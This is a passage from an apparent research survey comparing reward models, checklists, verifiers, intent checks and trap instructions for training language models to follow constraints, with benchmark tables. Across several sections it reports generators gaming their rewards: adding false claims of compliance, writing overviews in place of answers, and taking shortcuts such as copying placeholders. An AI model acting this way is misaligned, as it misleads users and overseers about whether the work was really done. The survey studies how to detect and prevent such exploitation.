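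Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to choose training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter generator. When the pairs came from the generator's own responses, it scored 58.2 on IFEval with pairs chosen by RewardAgent and 52.7 with pairs chosen by ArmoRM. When the pairs came from other models' responses, the gap was much smaller, at 59.4 to 58.6.

RewardAgent's constraint check needs no training on constraints, so a new type of hard constraint only requires a new function. That function may be wrong. In the VerIF experiments, automatically generated code often failed to pick the better response even on hard constraints. Nobody has compared how well such code works on common and unusual constraints. The main overhead is several extra model calls, although a system could write each function once and reuse it for every response to the same request.

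Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, leave the choice of method to the judge. Their reward model, ReVeR, has a 4-billion-parameter judge that reads a response with a list of criteria and decides for each one whether to run Python. It learned this from about 61,000 worked examples by a larger model. ReVeR also separates mandatory requirements from qualities that a response can have to a greater or lesser degree:

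score = Σ sᵢ + (1 / (101 × P)) × Σ qⱼ

Each sᵢ is 1 if the response meets a mandatory requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the P qualities gets a score qⱼ from 0 to 100. The second term is always below 1, so high quality scores can't make up for a missed requirement. However, the rule doesn't settle trade-offs between requirements. If five details are mandatory too, a 95-word notice with all five still scores higher than a 78-word notice with three.

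ReVeR was more accurate than larger reward models that compare two responses against a rubric, and it led them on every instruction-following benchmark in the comparison. Its training data included requests modelled on IFEval, so part of that advantage is on constraints like those it was trained on.

### Turning the request into a checklist

A checklist makes the judge consider every constraint, and judging constraints one at a time raised violation recall in the experiments described earlier. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built checklists for 130,000 requests from real chats. For each request, four small models wrote responses of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100.

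The same 72B model scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 of these scores. Where the model was confident that code could verify an item, it also wrote a program that returned 0 or 100, and the researchers averaged that result with the model's score. Suppose the model can't count and gives notices A and B 60 each on an item that requires using "harbour" twice. The program gives A 100 and B 0, so their final scores on that item are 80 and 30. The response's overall score is the weighted average of its item scores.

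Viswanathan and colleagues used these scores to choose preferred responses for direct preference optimisation, keeping the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The FollowBench column gives the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench |
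|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 |
| Checklist written from the request alone | 69.5 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 72.8 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, since both use the same judge sampled 25 times, although only the checklist version also runs code. The checklist did better on every measure, but on the strict version of IFEval it only avoided the losses that the other methods caused. Skywork's reward model was more accurate than the checklist on difficult conversational pairs (89.9% against 80.7%), but training with it produced a worse generator. Accuracy on a fixed test was again a poor predictor of how well a reward works in training.

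The code's contribution is less clear. Without it, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 73.8, but the score on format constraints rose from 64.0 to 68.7, while that on content constraints fell from 66.4 to 55.2. One would expect code to help most with format, so these category scores may be mostly noise.

Researchers disagree about whether the model writing the checklist should be given example responses. Viswanathan and colleagues got better results on IFEval and FollowBench when it was, as the second and last rows show. Liu and Wang object that such checklists focus on how the examples differ and can omit a requirement that all of them meet or all of them break. If every example notice is formal, the checklist may omit formality, and the generator then isn't rewarded for staying formal. The last row isn't strong evidence against them, because that checklist came from a simple prompt,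 while ReVeR first reasons about what the user wants and how a response could fail.

A rubric can also become better at separating good responses from bad ones while describing the request less well. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to prefer the right response. The judge's accuracy rose, but the rubrics agreed less with ones written by experts. Liu and Wang also used GRPO to train generators on several reward models. The generator trained on the most accurate pairwise rubric model added claims of compliance to its responses and scored lower on IFEval than it had before training.

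Viswanathan and colleagues found a related problem early on. Their generator sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a maximum-weight item to every checklist to test whether the response directly addressed the request and suited its context.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design with GRPO. A language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or "pitfall" (an error to avoid). In one version, a judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share met, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the other, the judge receives the whole list and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

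Weights can partly correct the partial-credit problem described earlier. If the 80-word limit is essential and has a weight of 1, and five optional details have a weight of 0.3 each, the 95-word notice with all five details scores 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. The 78-word notice with three details scores 1.9/2.5, or 0.76, so the shorter notice now scores higher. But a notice that breaks the limit would still outscore one that meets it if it included four more optional details. Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on medicine and science, so their results provide no direct evidence about users' constraints.

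The checklist method requires a lot of compute. Scoring took about 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with three hours to train the generator. Using 5 samples per item instead of 25 cut scoring time to 40 hours and made little difference on IFEval or InFoBench, but gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for content and situation constraints. The judge had no special training on constraints, so the experiment could not compare familiar constraint types with unfamiliar ones.

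### Training the verifier on human verdicts

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained a verifier on people's judgements of individual criteria. Annotators marked whether a response met each criterion and gave a reason. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, on about 5,000 prompts with these assessments. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts, where the reward was the share of the verifier's verdicts that matched the annotators'.

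| Verifier | F1 against human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

This is a large improvement, but the test data came from the same collection as the training data, so it shows only that the verifier can handle new examples of a familiar kind. The criteria were specific to each request, so they probably varied. That variety may help the verifier judge new criteria, as it seems to have helped DynaGuard, but He and colleagues did not test this by holding out any type of constraint.

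Training another copy of Maverick as a generator with this verifier raised its score from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with expert-written criteria. Its IFEval score barely changed (89.9 to 90.0), and its MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. MultiChallenge has only 273 prompts, so that gain is about eight prompts and could be chance.

It's unclear how much of the gain on AdvancedIF came from training the verifier. He et al. found that a generator trained with the untrained judge was more likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but this comparison was only qualitative. The verifier also depends on a second model that writes the criteria for each training prompt. That model's criteria matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.79, so even a perfect verifier would sometimes check the wrong criteria.

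In early runs, the generator added sentences claiming that it had followed all the instructions. The researchers then added two criteria for every prompt: the response had to be complete, and it had to be free of artefacts such as long self-evaluations. They report that this solved the problem, again based on examples. The fix is simple, and a similar instruction helped the judge in *OPD Before RL*, but it covers only tricks that the developers have already noticed.

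Building the verifier took a lot of human annotation. If each of the 19,000 prompts had about seven criteria, as is typical of the AdvancedIF benchmark, annotators had to write well over 100,000 verdicts and give reasons for each.

### Checking the task and setting traps

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added a separate "intent check", in which an LLM judge ignores the detailed constraints and assesses only whether the response fulfils the purpose of the request. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the response passes the intent check, all the code checks and all the judge's other criteria, and 0 otherwise. The earlier notice, which met all three constraints but gave no date, should fail the intent check.

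Trap instructions tested whether the generator was exploiting the checks. Each had an obvious shortcut, such as copying a placeholder instead of filling it in, or repeating a word to reach a required length. A simple program looked for the shortcut in the response. Its result never affected the reward, so training gave the generator no incentive to avoid detection.

The intent check lowered the share of traps that caught the generator from 14.5% to 7.6%. With code checks alone, this share reached 65.7% at its worst, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. One generator trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any generator trained with it, so choosing a model by IFEval score alone would have favoured one that cheated more.

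With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 72.6 to 83.7 and its FollowBench score from 52.0 to 56.1. Guo and colleagues treat FollowBench as a test outside the training domain because it is more open-ended, but they don't separate new constraint types from familiar ones. The intent check probably didn't cause most of the IFEval gain. The method also selects training requests that are neither too easy nor too hard, and turning off the filter for overly hard requests lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points.

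The traps cover only four kinds of shortcut, so a falling rate could also mean that the generator is using a different kind. The intent check has the usual weaknesses of an LLM judge, and it adds a judge call for each response. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced exploitation nearly as well as a 32-billion-parameter one, but with the smaller judge, the generator's average on general benchmarks fell by about two points.

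Goldstein and colleagues' results with a reward for content support the same idea. Yoon and colleagues' CALIF addresses the same failure without a judge.

### Refreshing the judge

A reward model that is accurate at first can become unreliable as the generator changes. The usual remedy, according to *CARE* (2026), is to collect new human feedback on the generator's latest responses and retrain the reward model, which is slow and expensive. Retraining this way should help, because Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked a generator's responses more accurately when trained on pairs from that generator.

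*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to follow instructions without new human labels. In each round, one model learns to write requests whose constraints the current generator fails to meet. A frozen copy of the generator filters out contradictory requests, and another frozen copy judges the responses. The generator is rewarded for the share of constraints that the judge marks as met. Copies of the improved generator then replace the filter and the judge for the next round.

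After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.9 to 78.6 on IFEval, from 47 to 51 on CFBench and from 55.1 to 59.0 on FollowBench. Two further rounds added almost nothing on IFEval. When Ren and colleagues kept the original judge and filter throughout, the final scores were 1.8, 1.0 and 1.9 points lower.

These differences are small, and their cause is uncertain. The judge's accuracy on 400 human-labelled examples was between 73% and 74% in every round, so refreshing it didn't measurably improve it. The refreshed filter may have mattered more, since removing the filter lowered scores by 3.2 to 6.0 points. The judge may also have improved on the new requests, which the fixed test wouldn't show. Over the three rounds, the constraints shifted from simple limits on sentences and paragraphs towards formats, roles and intended audiences. Measuring the judge's accuracy on those later constraints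 would have been close to a test on unseen types.

A judge copied from the generator probably makes the same mistakes. If the generator counts "harbourmaster" as "harbour", the copy may too, and refreshing the copy adds no outside information that could correct the mistake.

Ren et al. also found that rewarding only responses that met every constraint lowered scores by 1.8 to 2.6 points compared with rewarding the share of constraints met. He et al. found the opposite, with AdvancedIF scores of 58.1 for the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 for the share-based reward. Different training requests may explain the disagreement. SEIF selects requests that the generator fails, so an all-or-nothing reward would often give every response in a group zero.

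Developers can update the criteria instead of the judge. *CARE* does this during training, when a rubric turns out to have a loophole or to miss a new kind of exploitation. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such updates respond only to behaviour the generator has already shown, so it simulates exploitation and repairs the rubric before training. Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout scores responses on a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that a fixed template earns a high reward less reliably. Its experiments used medical and science rubrics, not constraints set by users.

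### Combining several judges

Averaging or voting across judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each pass 90% of satisfying notices and 20% of violating ones, with independent errors. A majority vote would pass 99% of the satisfying notices and 5.8% of the violating ones. In the earlier example, where only 100 of 1,000 notices satisfied the constraint, the share of accepted notices that satisfied it would rise from one third to about two thirds. If all five judges passed the same violating notices, the vote would pass them too.

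*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for generators trained on an average of several reward models. If the reward models' errors cancel out on average, the generator approaches the best achievable true reward, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n for n reward models. If the reward models share a bias, the generator instead approaches the behaviour that this bias favours. Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model are likely to share errors.

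The result on Peng's IFBench fits this warning. ArmoRM combined with a direct score from GPT-4o mini was right on 58.8% of pairs, between the roughly 63% and 56% that the two models scored separately. The models have different origins, but neither runs code, so they may well miscount the same notices.

An easier option is to take several votes from one judge. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), five votes raised an 8-billion-parameter rubric-based reward model's average accuracy on preference benchmarks from 70.1% to 73.0%, but took five times as much judging compute. Voting reduces random variation but doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors. Sensitivity to wording can be one of these errors, and training the judge to score paraphrases alike addresses it more directly.

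### The remedies compared

A judge's compute use matters more in reinforcement learning than in a one-off test, because the judge has to score every response at every step. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models suggests lightweight or cascaded checks where speed matters. For constraints, a cascade could check responses with code first and call a large judge only on those that pass.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Evidence on unseen constraints | Cost |
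|---|---|---|---|
| Code written for each hard constraint (RewardAgent) | Miscounting | No test by type, but it needs no training on constraints | Several model calls per request, plus running the code |
| Mandatory requirements ranked above quality (ReVeR) | Polish outweighing a violation | None; training included requests like IFEval's | About 61,000 worked examples, and a small judge that runs code |
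| Checklist | Individual constraints lost in an overall score | No test by type; the generator improved on three separate benchmarks | About four days on eight H100 GPUs for 130,000 requests |
| Verifier trained on human verdicts (AdvancedIF) | Errors in applying criteria | None; the test examples were of the same kind as the training data | Expert verdicts on about 19,000 prompts |
| Intent check (IFDecorator) | Empty responses that pass every check | Generator only, on FollowBench, with no test by type | One more judge call per response |
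| Trap instructions (IFDecorator) | Exploitation that goes unnoticed | None; they detect only known shortcuts | Low, but someone must anticipate the shortcuts |
| Refreshed judge (SEIF) | A judge that falls behind the generator | Constraints changed between rounds, but the judge's test did not | Repeated training rounds; much more with new human labels |
| Several judges or votes | Random errors | None; a simple pair of models did not help on Peng's IFBench | Rises with the number of judges or votes |
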